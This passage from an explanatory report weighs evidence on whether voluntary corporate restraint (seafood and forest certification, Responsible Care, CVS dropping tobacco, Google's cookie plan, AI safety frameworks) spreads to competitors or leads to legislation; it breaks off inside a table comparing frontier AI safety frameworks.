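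In 2017, fisheries in the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) program landed 14 percent of the global marine catch, and the council aimed for 20 percent by 2020 (Sustainable Brands' *MSC Celebrates 20 Years, Looks Ahead to the Future with New Targets*). The share was 20.6 percent in March 2025, according to MSC's *Annual Report 2025 summary* (2025), and 19.5 percent a year later. These figures include fisheries under assessment or suspension. Fisheries with valid certificates land 18.4 percent of the catch (MSC's *Progress and Partnership in Sustainable Seafood* (2026)).

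Companies sold 1.5 million tonnes of seafood with the MSC label in 2025–26, while certified fisheries caught roughly 14.6 million tonnes. Fish loses weight in processing, but the gap is so wide that most of the certified catch must reach customers without the label.

### Has certification slowed forest loss?

The most recent large study, *Forest loss persists despite certification and protection* (Taylor, Evans and Lindenmayer, 2026), found no detectable reduction in forest loss from either FSC or PEFC certification. It used satellite images to measure how much tree canopy each country lost every year from 2013 to 2023, and tested whether countries lost less after a larger share of their land was certified, allowing for differences in wealth, population, farmland, protected areas and wood production.

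Wood Central's *FSC and PEFC Alone Cannot Halt Global Deforestation* (2026) reports that national wealth was the only predictor of where forests survived in a sample of 91 countries, but this is true only of losses from fire. For other losses, logging and fuelwood production also mattered.

The study could easily have missed a real effect. If certified forests make up 5 percent of a country's forest and certification halves the losses there, the national total falls by only about 2.5 percent. The satellite data also count any clearing of the canopy as a loss, even if the owner replants after logging. The FSC and PEFC both allow logging, so a well-managed certified forest can still show a loss.

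Other country-level studies disagree about whether certification protects forests. According to FSC, Boubacar and Sissoko (2025) found that its certification helped to maintain or increase forest cover in a study of 70 countries from 2000 to 2021, especially in lower-middle-income countries. An earlier study by Damette and colleagues also linked FSC certification to less deforestation. Taylor and colleagues report that Yamamoto and Matsumoto found no significant link from 2002 to 2011 and saw signs that forest loss had moved to uncertified areas. One would expect this shift if retailers that made pledges bought certified wood and left the rest to other buyers.

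Comparing individual forests avoids the problem of national averages. Pushpendra Rana and Erin Sills matched certified logging areas in two states of the Brazilian Amazon with uncertified ones at similar distances from roads, sawmills and cities. FSC cites their results as evidence that it can do a great deal against deforestation there. But matching can't correct for everything, and an owner who volunteers for inspection may have intended to keep the forest standing anyway. A review for the United Nations' Green Climate Fund found too few rigorous evaluations of certification in developing countries to calculate an average effect.

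The results for wildlife are no stronger. *FSC forest certification effects on biodiversity* (Matias, Cagnacci and Rosalino, 2024) combined existing studies and found that certification had a neutral overall effect on the abundance of species.

Even a strict timber label could do little about the expansion of farmland, the main cause of deforestation. A retailer that refuses uncertified wood has no influence over a rancher who burns the trees to make pasture. The European Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026) reports that net forest loss now exceeds 5 million hectares a year, up from 3.6 million between 2010 and 2020.

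### Who gets certified

Critics have long argued that certification rewards producers who were already well managed or large enough to afford it. The location of certified forests gives this argument some support. North America and northern Europe had more than half of the FSC's certified area in 2023. PEFC (2026) reports that 54 percent of its certified area is in North America, 4 percent in Central and South America and 2 percent in Africa. Yet South America and Southeast Asia together lost about 76 million hectares of canopy to causes other than fire between 2013 and 2023, according to Taylor and colleagues.

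The average FSC forest certificate covers about 102,000 hectares, although some certificates cover groups of small owners. The FSC lists 606 certificates for small or lightly managed forests, 21 percent more than a year earlier, so certification among small producers is growing somewhat from a low base.

Fisheries show a similar pattern. National Fisherman's *US fisheries lead the world in MSC sustainability certification* reports that 90 percent of the American catch by volume meets the MSC standard, about five times the world average. Alaska pollock makes up about a tenth of the world's certified catch. The first developing-country fishery to qualify was Mexico's rock lobster fishery in 2004, seven years after the MSC was founded.

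Some fisheries do change their practices to qualify. According to the MSC, trawlers in British Columbia cut their accidental catch of coral and sponge by almost 90 percent before receiving a certificate in December 2025. The council counts 675 improvements by its fisheries over three years, of which 205 concerned fish stocks or the rules for setting catches. These are changes in practice, so the total does not show whether there are more fish or how many of the changes governments would have required anyway. Comparing certified with uncertified stocks would not answer these questions either, because healthy stocks qualify more easily.

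### From private standards to law

When WWF made the case for the MSC, it predicted that "where industry and the market lead, governments will likely follow" (ICSF's *Focus*). Governments did follow on timber, but slowly and with different requirements.

| Law | Adopted | What it prohibits | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Lacey Act amendment | 2008 | Trading wood that someone harvested illegally in its country of origin | 2008 |
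| EU Timber Regulation | 2010 | Placing illegally harvested timber on the EU market | 2013 |
| EU Deforestation Regulation | 2023 | Selling or exporting certain goods produced illegally or on land deforested after 2020 | December 30, 2026, for large and medium-sized companies |

The first two laws required only that loggers had obeyed local law. This is a much weaker requirement than the FSC's standard of good management, so neither law made that standard compulsory. The American timber industry supported the Lacey Act amendment because cheap illegal wood undercut its own, which gave Congress a reason to act that was unrelated to retailers' pledges.

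The European laws also require companies to investigate their supply chains. By 2017 WWF, which had recruited companies to a voluntary pledge in 1991, was helping them comply with the Timber Regulation (WWF (2017)). The pledges may have made such a law look more practical. B&Q had traced all its wood by 1993, and more than 68,000 FSC certificates now cover companies that track certified material as they process and sell it. A legislator could cite this experience when importers said tracing was impossible. The private standards plausibly contributed to the laws in this way, but this is far from proof that they caused them.

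The Deforestation Regulation covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood. Five of these are farm products that the timber labels never dealt with. Importers must give the location of every plot where the commodity was produced. The European Commission expects the law to prevent about 208,000 hectares of deforestation a year, around 5 percent of the loss linked to the seven commodities.

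The regulation was due to apply from December 2024, but the European Parliament and the member states have twice postponed it by a year. In May 2026 the European Commission proposed no further changes to the basic law and estimated that its simplifications had cut companies' annual compliance costs by about 75 percent. In July it removed leather and retreaded tires from the list of products and added soluble coffee and some palm oil derivatives, which will be covered a year later than the rest (EUbusiness' *Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation* (2026)). At the end of October the start date was still December 30 (Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026)). Most micro and small companies have until June 30, 2027 (EU Transition Pathways' *EU Deforestation Regulation EUDR new FAQ relevant operators*).

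The law has begun to influence private and national standards. Malaysia has upgraded its national standards for palm oil, rubber and timber to match the information the EU will require, and Indonesia is adapting its own.

### Whether a certificate counts as compliance

A company can't satisfy the Deforestation Regulation just by showing a certificate. The European Commission's *Guidance document for the regulation on deforestation-free products* (2026) allows importers to use certificates as evidence when they assess the risk that a product is illegal or linked to deforestation. But it rules out a "green lane" for certified goods, so importers still have to make their own checks and are liable if those checks fall short.

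One reason is that a certificate may not cover everything the law requires. Some labels require only a specified percentage of certified material in a product, while the regulation applies to all of it. An FSC label on a table gives the buyer some information about forest management, but not necessarily the coordinates of the plot or the date of the harvest.

Certification schemes told a meeting in August 2026 that they still did not know what evidence the authorities would consider credible. According to EFI (2026), buyers also apply different risk thresholds and use different satellite data, so one may accept a plot that another rejects. The European Commission plans to publish a list of certification schemes for the goods the law covers. This should make the schemes easier to compare, but importers will still have to do their own checks.

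## What statistical studies and experiments find

The companies in the preceding cases are famous partly because others followed them. Researchers who study hundreds of firms can estimate how often others follow, although they usually have to measure a milder step than giving up a product.

### Do competitors copy each other?

Two competitors that improve their conduct in the same year may be responding to the same customers or expected law, as many aerosol makers probably were in 1975. Cao, Liang and Zhan (2019), in *Peer effects of corporate social responsibility*, avoided this problem by studying close shareholder votes. Shareholders in American companies can propose, for example, that their company cut its emissions or treat its workers better. Whether a proposal wins 51 percent of the vote or 49 percent is mostly luck, so the result should be unrelated to what competitors were already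 planning. If competitors improve more after narrow passes than after narrow failures, the vote is probably the reason.

In May 2010, for example, 51.2 percent of the votes at the power company IDACORP supported a proposal to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Two days earlier, a proposal on carbon dioxide at the coal company Massey Energy had failed with 45.6 percent. The working paper behind the article covers 1,407 votes from 1997 to 2011 and 3,452 competitors. Cao and colleagues identified the competitors by comparing product descriptions in companies' annual filings. They then looked at each competitor's social-responsibility score the following year, which a ratings firm assigns on a scale from −4 to +4.

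Competitors scored 0.16 points higher after a vote narrowly passed than after one narrowly failed. That is a little over a third of the standard deviation, a measure of how much companies' scores typically differ. If the ratings firm looks for six good practices in a category, each worth a sixth of a point, the difference equals about one more practice for the average competitor. Cao and colleagues found no such jump at other vote shares, among companies that did not compete with the company holding the vote, or after votes on unrelated matters.

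The competitors mostly added voluntary initiatives in the same area as the proposal and did much less to reduce the practices that the ratings firm counted as harmful. The study is therefore good evidence that companies copy each other's voluntary initiatives, but weaker evidence that they would follow a rival in giving up a profitable business. It also concerns companies whose shareholders pushed them to act through non-binding votes.

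The main estimate rests on only 135 votes. Cao and colleagues counted a vote as close if it fell within about 16 percentage points of 50 percent, so a proposal with 35 percent support qualified. They adjusted for the size of the vote, and the result held when they halved the range, but outcomes across a range this wide are somewhat less random than the method assumes.

Copying was stronger among companies with very similar products and among those that more financial analysts followed. Competitors' share prices fell around the time a proposal passed. In the working paper, Cao and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that competitors were imitating others without thinking about the cost. In the published article, they called the copying a strategic response to a competitive threat, because the fall was larger for companies that would find it harder to catch up. On either reading, investors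 expected competitors to lose something. An earlier study by Flammer, which Cao and colleagues cite, found that the shares of the company that passed the proposal tended to rise. A company can therefore raise its rivals' costs without any law if those rivals feel they have to match it.

### Responsible Care and free-riding

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care program is the best-studied case of companies restraining themselves as a group. The trade association started it in 1989, five years after the Bhopal disaster. During the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so one company's accidents hurt careful companies too.

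When companies share a reputation, each has a reason to let the others pay for improving it. Suppose an industry has ten equal firms, and each could spend $10 million on safety. One firm's spending improves the industry's reputation enough to add $30 million to the industry's profits, or $3 million per firm. If all ten spend the money, each comes out $20 million ahead, but a firm that spends nothing while the other nine spend gains $27 million. This is free-riding, and if every firm reasons the same way, none of them spends anything. But a firm with half the industry's sales would get back about $15 million from its own $10 million, so it would spend the money even if no other firm did.

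Nash, who has written about trade associations' environmental codes, points out that companies can get many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) reports that chemical companies that stayed out tended to be small or to make few chemicals. Lenox was more worried about two problems inside such programs. Companies with poor records may join to hide among better ones (adverse selection), and members may make less effort once membership protects them from criticism (moral hazard).

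Responsible Care did little to prevent either. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no pollution levels. A member could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress, and for at least the first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." This was partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can go in punishing each other. The American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body had stronger means of enforcement. It twice gave its assessment of a member to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

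King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care worked anyway. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, by which time 160 firms were members. They used the toxic-release reports the EPA has required since 1987, gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, and compared each plant with plants of similar size making similar products.

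Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, as were companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business. King and Lenox found no evidence that members then reduced their pollution faster than non-members, and Lenox later wrote that there was weak evidence they reduced it more slowly. The industry as a whole was getting cleaner, and in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

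The comparison has some weaknesses. King and Lenox did not know how much each plant produced, so they estimated its size from the number of employees. Toxic releases also do not measure everything the codes covered, such as emergency planning. Finally, the codes called for members to train their suppliers and customers. If that training improved some non-members' performance, comparing members with them would make Responsible Care look less effective than it was.

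Companies that choose to join may also differ from the rest in ways the data do not record. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, corrected for this in a study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, and the result was no more favorable to the program. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite both this study and King and Lenox's as evidence that voluntary programs can be counterproductive, although they also cite two studies that found such programs quite effective. Darnall and Sides's (2008) meta-analysis found that, overall, participants in voluntary environmental programs did not improve more than non-participants.

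Responsible Care did better on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, studied 2,963 plants and found that membership helped prevent accidents. Perhaps members took accidents more seriously because a single one could damage the whole industry's reputation, as Bhopal had, while a few extra tons of routine emissions would not.

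The industry later tightened Responsible Care, and by 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and required outside verification of members' security. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King cites a government report that partly credited his and Lenox's research with improving the program. He adds that effective programs tend to use outside inspectors and to be backed by a threat from campaigners or the government.

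These findings also weaken the case for letting an industry pre-empt a law with voluntary cuts, because that case depends on the cuts being binding. Responsible Care had no reliable way to make its members cut anything. Maxwell and colleagues cite a report that Union Carbide, the company responsible for the Bhopal plant, had even used its membership as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices.

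### Does the threat of a law produce restraint?

If firms restrain themselves to avoid regulation, they should show more restraint where regulation is more likely. Maxwell and colleagues looked for this pattern in releases of 17 toxic chemicals across American states from 1987 to 1992. Total releases fell by 40 percent, although no regulation required the cuts.

The researchers measured the threat of regulation by the number of Sierra Club and NRDC members per resident. States with more members had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped by their main polluting industries. But people who care about the environment may choose to live in cleaner states, which would produce the same pattern. So the researchers predicted each state's membership from its education, income, voting record and other characteristics, and compared the predictions with releases. This helps only if those characteristics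 have no other connection with pollution. A state with many graduates, for example, might also have newer, cleaner factories.

The public also learned about the releases during this period, as the government first published companies' figures in June 1989. Maxwell and colleagues cite a study by Hamilton, which found that those companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day. Another study found that the companies with the largest losses later cut their releases more than others in their industry. Maxwell and colleagues argue that publication made it easier for citizens to organize, which increased the threat of regulation. But a company might also cut its releases because the figures shocked its investors or neighbors, even if it expected no new law. Nobody collected the data before 1987, so there is no earlier trend for comparison.

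In February 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. It offered good publicity and technical help, with no penalty for refusing. Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 42 percent between 1991 and 1994, while those of the other reported chemicals fell by 22 percent. Companies may have seen the request as a warning of regulation to come. The 17 chemicals may also have been easier to replace than the others.

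The state data concern only the first half of the pre-emption argument, that a likely law leads firms to act, and not whether the firms' action then prevented the law. In a model by Egorov and Harstad (2017), self-regulation saves the government administrative costs but also delays regulation. This is difficult to test with real laws, so researchers have asked people about hypothetical ones.

### Voluntary action and support for a law

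In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked people whether they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks, then described something companies might do voluntarily and asked again. For example, the companies might promise containers with 30 or 70 percent recycled content. Depending on the version, half or all of the companies took part.

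Fairly modest voluntary programs reduced support for regulation in all three groups, most strongly when every company took part. Malhotra (2019) describes simulations based on the results, in which supporters of regulation prevailed in 68 percent of cases without any voluntary action, 16 percent when all companies took a small step, and 4 percent when all took a large step. Most of the effect therefore came from having every company do at least a little.

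If this is right, rivals that copy a company's self-restraint can make legislation less likely. When one company acts alone, most of the problem remains, so there is still a case for a law. Once the whole industry adopts a weaker version of the company's measures, people may conclude that a law is no longer needed. Responsible Care, which nearly every large chemical company joined, fits this description better than DuPont's or BP's decisions do.

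Later experiments found much smaller effects. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, tested real pledges on more than 2,800 people chosen to resemble the American population. In their first experiment, reading about Coca-Cola's promises to reduce plastic waste did not significantly change participants' support for a law requiring refundable deposits on bottles. It improved their opinion of the company's morals and credibility, but did not make them more likely to be persuaded by Coca-Cola's position on the law.

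The second experiment was about neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. Kim and colleagues chose this topic because few people have firm opinions about it and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on it. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts to limit the insecticides became slightly more supportive of regulation, by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. Two reactions seem to have partly offset each other. These participants thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, which was associated with more support for regulation, but they also thought the problem was already being solved, which was associated with less support.

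Kim and colleagues then repeated the earlier test, in which a whole industry acts. They found no effect across the full sample, but support for regulation fell by less than 2 points among participants who had clearly taken in the information. In two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, Dana and Nadler (2019, *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*) found that a company's announcement can increase support for a law, depending on a person's politics.

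One company's pledge probably does little to change public opinion in either direction. It is less certain whether an industry-wide pledge weakens support for a law. Kim and colleagues did not test activists or officials, who usually have more influence over what a government writes into a rule. All these experiments measured what people said shortly after reading a few paragraphs. A real pledge may affect people differently after months of news coverage and lobbying.

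### Rules that hurt competitors

Some researchers have looked for companies that support a rule because it would cost their rivals more than it costs them. Kennard (2020) argued that this explains why some firms support climate regulation that raises their own costs. Perlman studied pesticide makers, which must give regulators safety data on their products. Once a pesticide's patent expires and other manufacturers can sell cheap copies, the original maker has a reason to reveal the product's risks, because a restriction would hurt the copies and send farmers to its newer, patented pesticide.

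The dates rule out expiring patents as DuPont's reason for giving up CFCs, but Perlman's work shows that such a motive is plausible. It also gives regulators a reason to ask what else a company sells when it volunteers bad news about an old product. The news may still be true, because a company that wants its competitors' copies restricted can achieve that by disclosing a real danger it had little reason to mention while its patent lasted.

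### What averages can miss

The case histories and the statistics agree most on the importance of a likely law. DuPont stopped looking for CFC substitutes when the threat of regulation faded and resumed when it returned, much as the model behind the state data would predict. Both also show that competition affects which companies follow. The companies in Cao and colleagues' study copied their closest competitors most, and the home-improvement chains that followed Home Depot sold much the same goods to the same customers.

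The evidence is more mixed on how officials react. In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, voluntary action made officials less interested in strict rules. In 1988, by contrast, the head of the EPA welcomed DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs and later called for a complete phase-out. The difference may be in what the companies offered. A promise of more recycled plastic is an alternative to a ban on plastic packaging, while DuPont's promise to end production altogether made a ban look practical. None of these studies directly tests Denicolò's idea that governments learn from early movers what a rule would cost.

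An average can also hide a rare but very large effect. Suppose one company in each of 200 industries makes a pledge. In 199 industries nothing changes, and in the other, every company follows and the industry's pollution falls by half. The average reduction across industries is a quarter of 1 percent, which a statistical study would almost certainly miss. Such effects may also take years. Cao and colleagues looked at competitors one year after a vote, but more than two years passed between DuPont's promise and the London agreement to end CFC production.

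Comparing participants with non-participants also makes it hard to tell whether restraint leads to a law, because a law applies to both groups. If Responsible Care had persuaded Congress to limit toxic releases across the whole industry, members and non-members would have cut their pollution together, and King and Lenox's comparison could still have shown no difference between them. Their results are strong evidence against the claim that membership made companies cleaner than their competitors, but they are much weaker evidence on whether one company's example can change the rules for everyone.

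## What the famous cases leave out

SC Johnson, DuPont and Volvo are famous as first movers because others later did something similar, so lessons drawn from their histories can be wrong even if every account is accurate.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

Survivorship bias is one form of a wider error that political scientists call selecting on the dependent variable, or choosing cases because they share the outcome one wants to explain. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) gives an example. Researchers had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, all of which had fast-growing economies. All five governments kept workers and unions under control, and many of the researchers concluded that this helped a poor country grow. Geddes scored a much larger group of developing countries on how far they repressed labor, and found that repression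 was just as common in slow-growing countries as in fast-growing ones.

Geddes also tested Theda Skocpol's argument, based mainly on France, Russia and China, that foreign military threats help cause revolutions. In Latin American countries with the social conditions Skocpol thought necessary, she found seven serious military defeats with no revolution in the next 20 years, and only one that led to a revolution. She did not consider this a final refutation, because she had not picked the countries at random and her measure of threat was crude.

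The year a study ends can cause the same problem. Albert Hirschman ended his study of Chilean inflation in 1961, after two unusually good years, and suggested that the country would learn to control it. Inflation did not stay low. A historian of BP who stopped in 2002, when the company met its first climate target early, would have missed the targets it later dropped.

Jerker Denrell found a related problem in management advice. Companies with bad strategies close or change course, so evidence about those strategies becomes scarce, as Stanford GSB (2004) explains. Suppose 100 companies each earn $10 million a year and take a gamble that doubles the profits of half of them and bankrupts the rest. The average profit across all 100 is still $10 million, but anyone who studies only the survivors will find 50 companies earning $20 million each, and may recommend the gamble to others.

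Geddes still valued studies of successes because they show in detail how something happened and suggest possible causes. DuPont's history can explain how a producer came to support a ban on its own product, but not how often a similar promise would have the same effect.

### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose 100 companies each give up a profitable practice on their own, and in 10 cases the rest of the industry follows. Someone suspects that restraint spreads when the first company has a substitute ready to sell.

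| | Spread | Did not spread | Total | Chance of spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute ready | 9 | 60 | 69 | 13% |
| No substitute | 1 | 30 | 31 | 3% |
| All moves | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10% |

Having a substitute makes a company about four times as likely to be followed, but the chance is still only 13 percent. A researcher who studies only the 10 successes finds a substitute in 90 percent of them and may wrongly tell companies that they will probably be followed if they have one.

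The successes alone cannot even show that the substitute matters. If 81 of the 90 failures had also had one, the 10 successes would look the same, but the chance of success would be 10 percent with or without a substitute.

### CVS stops selling tobacco

Some cases of real self-restraint that rivals did not copy are fairly well documented. Ford gave up its 1956 safety campaign within a model year, and AI developers have sometimes held back a model without competitors doing the same. The drugstore chain CVS provides some of the best evidence, because researchers measured what its customers did after it stopped selling tobacco.

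In September 2014 CVS stopped selling tobacco in its more than 7,800 American stores. According to Fortune (2015), tobacco had brought in about $2 billion in sales a year. The company had just renamed itself CVS Health, so the decision also suited its marketing, but CVS still gave up a lawful and profitable product.

*Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)* (Polinski, Howell and colleagues, 2017) followed 8,952 households that bought cigarettes in the summer before CVS stopped selling them. Among those that had bought them only at CVS, 31 percent stopped buying for at least six months, compared with 19 percent of those that had never bought them there. The CVS-only households were lighter smokers to begin with. After adjusting for this and other differences, the researchers found that these households were 38 percent more likely to stop,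 but there were only 185 of them. Households that had bought cigarettes both at CVS and elsewhere were no more likely to stop than those that had never bought them at CVS, presumably because they already knew where else to go.

The researchers also compared 13 states where CVS had at least 15 percent of the market with three states where it had no stores. They estimated that smokers in the 13 states bought 95 million fewer packs over eight months, with a plausible range of 39 million to 152 million, and described this as a 1 percent reduction in those states. These two figures seem inconsistent, because 95 million packs is about 1 percent of what the whole country bought in eight months, going by national sales figures in Fortune (2019). Either the percentage for the 13 states should be higher or the number of packs should be lower.

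A study that CVS did not write, *Tobacco-Free Pharmacies and U.S. Adult Smoking Behavior* (2020), points in the same direction. According to Counter Tobacco's *Tobacco Free Pharmacies*, the study's main finding was that over two years, attempts to quit rose by 2.21 percent among smokers in counties with many CVS stores, relative to smokers in places with none. CVS's decision probably did some good even though most smokers could buy cigarettes elsewhere.

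### What other pharmacies and lawmakers did

CVS's main competitors did not follow when it dropped tobacco. In March 2014 the attorneys general of 28 states and territories wrote to Walmart, Walgreens, Rite Aid, Safeway and Kroger, asking them to stop selling it (Ohio Attorney General's *DeWine Spearheads National Effort Calling on Major Pharmacies to Stop Selling Tobacco* (2014)). Five years later, no other major pharmacy chain had done so, according to Truth Initiative's *Tobacco & Pharmacies* (2019).

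Walgreens and Rite Aid had a commercial reason to keep selling cigarettes. Cigarettes were a small and shrinking business for drugstores, but they brought people into the shops while both chains' other non-pharmacy sales were falling. Walgreens kept selling tobacco even though, in a 2018 survey of its customers, 64 percent said they would shop there just as often if it stopped, and 27 percent said they would come more often.

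Walgreens stopped selling e-cigarettes in 2019, amid concern about teenagers using them. But Bloomberg Law's *Walgreens Starts Selling Vapes for the First Time Since 2019* (January 2026) reported that the chain had started again after a private equity firm bought it. The e-cigarette maker Juul said about 6,000 of the chain's nearly 8,000 stores had Juul products or soon would.

CVS was the first of the big drugstore chains to stop selling tobacco, but not the first large retailer. Others had already stopped, including Target in 1996 and the supermarket chain Wegmans in 2008. Some stopped later, such as the supermarket chain Stop & Shop in 2024, ten years after CVS, according to The Washington Times (2024).

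Laws have spread further than voluntary withdrawals. *Ending the Sale of Tobacco in California Pharmacies* (Gordon, Corelli and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 250 American municipalities that prohibit tobacco sales in pharmacies, along with Massachusetts (2018), New York (2020) and Maine (2025). San Francisco passed the first such law in 2008, so CVS did not start the trend, but it may have helped later bills by providing evidence. The legislator who introduced a similar bill in California cited research on CVS to show that removing tobacco had an effect. CalMatters' *AB 957* (2025) records that the Assembly passed the bill 64 to 4 in June 2025, but a Senate committee voted it down the same month. The committee agreed to reconsider, but the legislator canceled the next hearing, in June 2026.

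### Google keeps third-party cookies

In early 2020 Google said its Chrome browser would stop supporting third-party cookies within two years (Fortune, 2024), a promise of restraint that it later withdrew. These small files let advertising companies follow people from one website to another and build profiles of their interests. Google was following its rivals, since Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox were ahead of Chrome in blocking such cookies by default. But Google earned far more from advertising than Apple or Mozilla did and had more to lose.

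Google planned to replace third-party cookies with a set of tools called the Privacy Sandbox, which would let advertisers target and measure ads with less tracking. It dropped an early version after both the advertising industry and privacy advocates objected. In early 2024 it removed third-party cookies for 1 percent of Chrome users as a trial, according to CPO Magazine. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that Britain's competition authority ordered a pause, and that Google gave up the phase-out in July 2024.

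A competition authority had good reason to take an interest, because removing cookies could have raised costs for Google's rivals more than for Google, whether or not Google intended this. Google learns a great deal about people directly from its search engine and YouTube, while smaller advertising companies depend more on cookies.

In April 2025 Google confirmed that Chrome would not block third-party cookies by default, except in its private browsing mode. It has since decided to scrap the tools meant to replace them. Windows Report's *Google Is Scrapping Privacy Sandbox APIs as Chrome Keeps Third-Party Cookies* says few companies had adopted the tools and no other browser had. A list of completed acts of self-restraint would leave out Google's plan to block the cookies, although for more than four years it looked like a major change to online advertising.

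### Dow's profitable example

Other companies may decline to copy a measure even when it saves money. Linda Greer of NRDC worked with Dow Chemical to find cheap ways to reduce toxic emissions from its plant in Midland, Michigan. The project cut those emissions by 37 percent and saved $5.6 million a year. NRDC then invited 65 other companies to try similar projects, and none accepted. Lyon reported this in Regulation after hearing Greer speak at a conference.

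Dow gave up no profit, so this was not self-restraint, but the lack of sacrifice makes the refusals more striking. The companies may have distrusted an environmental group that wanted to look inside their factories, or thought their own engineers had already found the savings. Whatever the reason, the case weakens the assumption that a good example will spread once others can see it works.

### Company histories and expected laws

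First movers often write their own histories, as SC Johnson and Volvo did. CVS funded the study of its own decision, and CVS employees wrote it. The study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and discusses its limitations at length, so the company's involvement is no reason to dismiss it. But a company has much less reason to pay for research into a move that achieved nothing.

Companies that change their minds also describe what happened in the best light. *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome* (Chavez, 2025), Google's announcement that it was keeping third-party cookies, began by saying the company was "encouraged that the industry is innovating."

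A second distortion arises when a company acts because it expects a law. The law then comes after the company's move but isn't caused by it. Lyon saw signs of this in 2003, when American companies that could cut greenhouse gases cheaply were already competing for the credits they hoped a future law would give them.

An invented example shows how strong the illusion can be. Suppose new laws are already coming in 20 of 100 industries. In 15 of those 20, one company sees the law coming and acts early. In five of the other 80, a company acts early for its own reasons. Laws then arrive in 15 of the 20 industries where a company acted early (75 percent) and in 5 of the 80 where none did (about 6 percent). Early action seems to make a law 12 times as likely, even though it had no effect.

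### How to draw a fair sample

For a fair test, researchers would search the trade press of several industries over a fixed period and list every company that announced it would give up a lawful and profitable practice. If the list was too long, they would pick cases from it at random, as Geddes recommends. Google's promise would enter the sample in 2020 and stay there after the company withdrew it.

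The researchers would also have to choose the outcome and the deadline before looking at what happened. A researcher who chose them afterward could call CVS's decision to stop selling tobacco either a failure or a success. CVS was still the only one of the five largest pharmacy chains to have stopped in 2017 (*The Impact of the CVS Removal of Tobacco Products on Cigarette Consumption*), so it failed if success meant that another would follow within three years. But it succeeded if success meant that at least one state would ban tobacco sales in pharmacies within five years. Collier and Mahoney (1996) note in *Insights and Pitfalls* that arguments about selection bias often get stuck on how to define the outcome.

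To account for expected laws, the researchers would record how likely a law seemed on the day of each announcement, for instance whether a legislature was already considering a bill. They would then compare each industry with one that faced a similar threat but had no first mover. They would also check again some years after the deadline, because a firm may reverse its decision years later, as Walgreens did when it resumed selling e-cigarettes after more than six years.

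Cao and colleagues' study of shareholder votes meets several of these conditions. It includes failed proposals and measures competitors' responses at a fixed time, but few of the initiatives it covers involved giving up a product. NRDC's 65 invitations are also useful because the number of refusals is known, but they came from an outside group and were for a money-saving project.

A fair sample would also have to be large. In the invented example of 100 moves, 69 companies had a substitute. Even if substitutes made no difference, there would be about a one in eight chance that at least nine of the 10 successes had one. With 300 moves in the same proportions, the chance that at least 27 of the 30 successes had one would be less than 1 percent.

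## AI safety frameworks, from one company's policy to state law

Anthropic's 2023 safety framework set out when an AI model would be too dangerous to train or release without stronger safeguards. By July 2026 three American states had passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish such frameworks, but Anthropic had withdrawn the most demanding promise in its own.

### From a proposal to twelve frameworks

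The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a developer specifies what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until those protections improved. METR published this on September 26, a week after Anthropic's policy came out, but had already been consulting several organizations about it. METR thought widespread adoption would significantly reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

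From the start, Anthropic hoped its competitors would copy its policy. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its 2023 reply to the British government, the company wrote that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. Looking back in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) called this a "race to the top," in which similar policies would spread and then become voluntary industry standards or inform laws.

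OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments they would publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks by December 2025, so at least eight of the 20 companies that made the promise were missing from the count.

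Several companies waited until the deadline, the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote during that summit, lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. Nearly half of the 11 companies that followed Anthropic thus published their frameworks when governments were about to check on them.

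### What the companies copied

METR compared the 12 frameworks and recorded which elements each one contained.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Measures against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
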